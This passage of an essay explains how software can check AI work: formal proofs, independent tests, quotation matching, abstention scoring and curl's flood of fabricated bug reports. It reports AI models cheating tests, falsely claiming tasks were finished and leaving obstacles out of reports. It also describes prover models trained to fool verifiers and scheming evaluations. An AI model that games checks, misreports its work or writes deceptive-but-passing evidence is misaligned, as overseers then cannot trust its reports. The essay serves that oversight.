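Having the expert write the statement before the AI starts is even safer. Reservoir, an online index of Lean packages, describes a tool that checks whether a proof establishes a given statement from permitted assumptions. A statement with a blank for the AI to fill in leaves a loophole. For example, an AI asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true could put the hypothesis itself in the blank. Its proof that the hypothesis is true exactly when the hypothesis is true would pass the check without answering the question.

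The checking software can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that it also passed an outdated version of an independent checker, which had a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report. Lean now comes with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*), and one of them has its own formal proof of consistency. Breitner, who supervised the AI that wrote that checker, has not yet seen an AI try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). For now, a mistaken statement therefore seems to be a greater risk than a faulty checker.

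### Tests and repeatable runs

Most computer programs come without a formal proof, but people can require an AI to show that its program passes tests. The AI shouldn't be the only one writing those tests. Suppose an AI writes a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year, then tests it on 2020, 2023 and 2024. All three tests pass, but the program is wrong about 1900 and 2100, because a year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The tests miss the error because the AI wrote them with the same misunderstanding. Someone who wrote tests from the official calendar rules, without seeing the program, would probably have included 1900.

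Software can also test the program independently of its author, who might write 400 tests that all miss the mistake. If the software picks years at random and compares the program's answers with a trusted calendar, 0.75% of its picks will expose the mistake, so 400 picks have about a 95% chance of finding it.

An AI may also tamper with tests or misreport its results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites reports by AI companies on two models from earlier in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished. An employer should therefore keep some tests where the AI can't read or change them, and have separate software run them and report the result.

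For a data analysis, the AI can hand over the data, the program and the exact command it used. Software then repeats the run on a clean computer and compares the result with the number in the report. This catches invented and mistyped numbers without anyone reading the program. It doesn't catch mistakes in the method or the data. If the AI had loaded the wrong town's table for the council's report, the rerun would produce the same wrong growth rate.

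### Quotations matched by software

The AI can attach to each factual claim the exact passage that supports it. Software then searches the source for the passage and deletes the claim if the passage isn't there. Khan and colleagues used a tool like this to mark genuine quotations in their debates. Such a tool would also remove invented quotations from court decisions before a lawyer saw them, and it works just as well on the hundredth claim as on the first.

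Software that checks an AI's quotations against the source must require the wording to match exactly. "Patients should not take these together" and "Patients should take these together" differ by one word, so software that accepts near matches could pass a quotation with the opposite meaning. The software can safely ignore line breaks and the shape of quotation marks. An exact quotation can still mislead if the AI leaves out the start of a sentence. Requiring whole sentences prevents that, but the AI could still omit an exception in the next paragraph.

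Someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, but designers can sometimes have software do part of the checking. Many statistics offices give each town a code. If the AI has to copy the code from the table it used, software can compare it with the code for the council's town and reject the growth rate from the other town, even if nobody on the council notices that the two towns share a name.

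### Abstaining

When an AI has no good evidence, it should decline to answer. Current models differ greatly in how often they do. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and measures how often they guess when they can't answer correctly. In November 2026, it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The low rates show that a leading model doesn't have to guess often.

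These rates measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest gives 10 wrong answers. A model that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on a fifth of the rest has a lower rate, but it gives 12 wrong answers and leaves 48 questions unanswered.

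Developers can discourage guessing through the way they score answers in training. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model never loses by guessing. If a wrong answer costs c points, the model scores best by answering only when

chance of being right > c / (1 + c).

A developer can set c to the number of right answers it would take to make up for one wrong one. With c = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with c = 19 it is 95%. The threshold works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right.

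Abstaining requires no effort from the user at the time, but she can't tell whether an answer she does receive was a guess. Someone has to measure beforehand how often the model guesses, using questions with known answers, and the results may not hold for the questions she asks.

### Reporting what went wrong

An agent should also report which steps failed, what it didn't check and what it assumed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two tests in which the new models were less likely than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

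This duty is the hardest for a lay checker to enforce, because a report that leaves out a problem looks just like a report on a job without problems, and she would have to read the whole log to tell them apart. Software can do some of this for her. The log records failed commands and files that wouldn't open, and a program can add them to the report if the agent doesn't. Assumptions are harder to detect, such as the child's ticket price that an agent estimated in the aquarium task. A compulsory entry for estimated prices would help a little, because even if the agent writes "none", a program can check that answer against the prices on the websites it visited.

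Disclosure that nobody can check tends not to last. The curl project asked people who reported security flaws to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used it.

### Cheap claims and the curl project

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. For years the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who found security flaws in it. Chatbots then made it easy to write a convincing report without finding anything. One example in the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk by curl's lead developer Stenberg (2026), describes a crash that never happened in a function that doesn't exist, complete with made-up output from a debugging tool.

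Suppose a report costs its sender $1 and has a 1% chance of earning $500. The sender gains $4 on average, so sending hundreds is profitable. If each false report takes an hour to dismiss, the team spends 99 hours on false reports for every real flaw. curl paid only for flaws its team had confirmed, which in principle put the burden of proof on the sender, but the team still had to disprove each detailed story before it could safely reject it.

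The curl project ended its bounty on February 1, 2026, and moved its security reports to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *curl security moves again* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake. On March 1, curl went back to accepting reports on its old platform, HackerOne, but still paid no rewards. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that fabricated reports have practically disappeared since the spring. Removing the money may have driven some senders away, but AI models also improved during those months, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

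Many reports now include a reproducer, a piece of code that triggers the problem. Reproducers used to be hard to write, and Stenberg says they now take "just a prompt or two". A reproducer is much better evidence than a description of a crash, because the team can run it. But it shows only that something goes wrong, not whether an attacker could exploit it.

In November 2026, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 reports of security flaws with reproducers. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg describes the team's verdicts:

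| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The evidence was good, since 41 of the 45 reports had found a real problem, but the team still had to decide how serious each problem was. The team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a flaw, which lowered the number it confirmed.

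Good reports can therefore overload a team too. In one week in October, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026). The project now allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time. This limit gives people a reason to send their best work first, because a poor proposal takes the place of a better one. Since October 26, reports of low or medium severity have gone to a public list, where anyone can help assess them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, curl also asks people to explain problems briefly and in their own words. AI-written reports often run to hundreds of lines, so a maintainer has to read a lot before she can start to judge them.

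### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can train models to write work that people can check quickly. In the best-known attempt, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large "prover" model solved grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller "verifier" model, in one case a thousandth of the prover's size, checked its solutions.

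In each round of training, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mix of solutions from earlier rounds. They then trained the prover in two roles. It received the highest reward for convincing the verifier with right solutions in the "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in the "sneaky" role. The next verifier learned from the deceptive solutions and became harder to fool, so a sneaky prover took longer to find mistakes that would pass.

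The researchers also asked human contractors to judge solutions in 45 seconds each. For comparison, they had trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The contractors became noticeably slower and less accurate at judging them. With the helpful prover's solutions, the contractors became faster and more accurate as training went on. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover had become much better at the problems.

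The prover trained to write legible solutions was worse at solving the problems than the prover trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that a model could avoid it by finding the answer in whatever way works best and then writing a separate proof for the reader.

These results matter for hurried checkers because the training reduced the work of checking. But the problems were grade-school mathematics, which requires little skill, and training both models required problems with known answers. The method also produced a model that was good at deceiving people. In a pilot study with some design flaws, contractors caught fewer of the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds.

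The verifier's size also mattered. When it was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but people again struggled to follow its work. Later projects have also trained models against an AI checker. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, trained a solver against an auditor that wrote tests, so training didn't reward the solver for writing programs that a person could follow.

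### Evidence that passes but misleads

If an AI's work has to pass a check, training will favour whatever passes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training on human approval concentrates an AI's errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Irrelevant citations already make people trust an answer more, so requiring evidence could make wrong answers more persuasive. A company can measure this by planting wrong answers, each with the best evidence an AI can find for it, and counting how many pass review.

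The specification may also require the wrong thing. A council that demands a source for every number may get a report with perfect sources but no mention of the clinic about to open across the river. Experts can revise the specification after such a failure, but until they do, software will keep approving reports with the same flaw.

More evidence also takes longer to read. One 50-word quotation for each of the report's hundred claims adds 5,000 words, or about 20 minutes of reading. Software should therefore check most of the evidence, and the person should see only what it couldn't settle. In debate, Bob similarly saves the judge work by pointing to a single disputed step.

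The hardest cases are tasks with no clear test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) discusses one such case, safety research in which someone eventually has to judge whether AI agents have shown that the next model isn't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Developers can't safely put the model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

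Suppose ten papers each conclude that the model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and would all be wrong if it were false, a 10% chance that it is false makes the risk at least 10%. Every calculation could pass a software check without revealing the shared assumption. Reviewers may also not know what to look for, because an AI can make mistakes that a person wouldn't. One example in the paper is a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

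Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing review methods on research questions that experts have settled, using results too recent to be in the model's training data. These tests could show how often reviewers accept a convincing but wrong conclusion. Default rejection is still possible for such tasks, but it would mean not releasing the model, and a company under commercial pressure may prefer to lower the standard of evidence.

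### A specification for a visa question

Visa rules are much easier to specify. The travel agent in the earlier example skipped checks because each one cost her 60 cents and was worth only 20 cents to her. Her agency could instead program its booking system to issue a ticket only after the AI supplies the following evidence.

| What the AI must show | What software checks |
|---|---|
| The customer's nationality and the passport's expiry date, from a scan | Both match the passport's machine-readable strip, and the passport is valid for long enough |
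| The complete section of a government web page that states the visa rule | The website is on the agency's list of official sites, and the text is on the page today |
| The nationality, purpose of travel and longest stay that the rule covers | The nationality matches the passport, and the booked stay is short enough |
| The same evidence for every country where the customer changes planes | No stop in the booking is missing |
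| A list of pages that wouldn't open and anything the AI assumed | The log contains no other failed pages |

If any evidence is missing or fails a check, the screen shows "not confirmed" and the case goes to the agency's visa specialist. The case also goes to the specialist if the section contains a word such as "unless" or "except", because the software can't determine whether an exception applies. The AI can also abstain, with the same result. The specialist would get some unnecessary cases, and the agency could adjust the rules after seeing how many.

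The travel agent still has to answer one question, "What will the customer do there?" She chooses a holiday, work, study or something else, and the system doesn't preselect an answer. Software then compares her choice with the purpose the rule covers. If the question were "Is everything correct?", she could say yes without looking, but this one is about a fact that only the customer knows. Asking him takes about ten seconds, which costs her 3 cents.

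She could still choose "holiday" every time without asking. The agency can prevent this by sending the question to the customer's phone, since he is the one who would lose his holiday.
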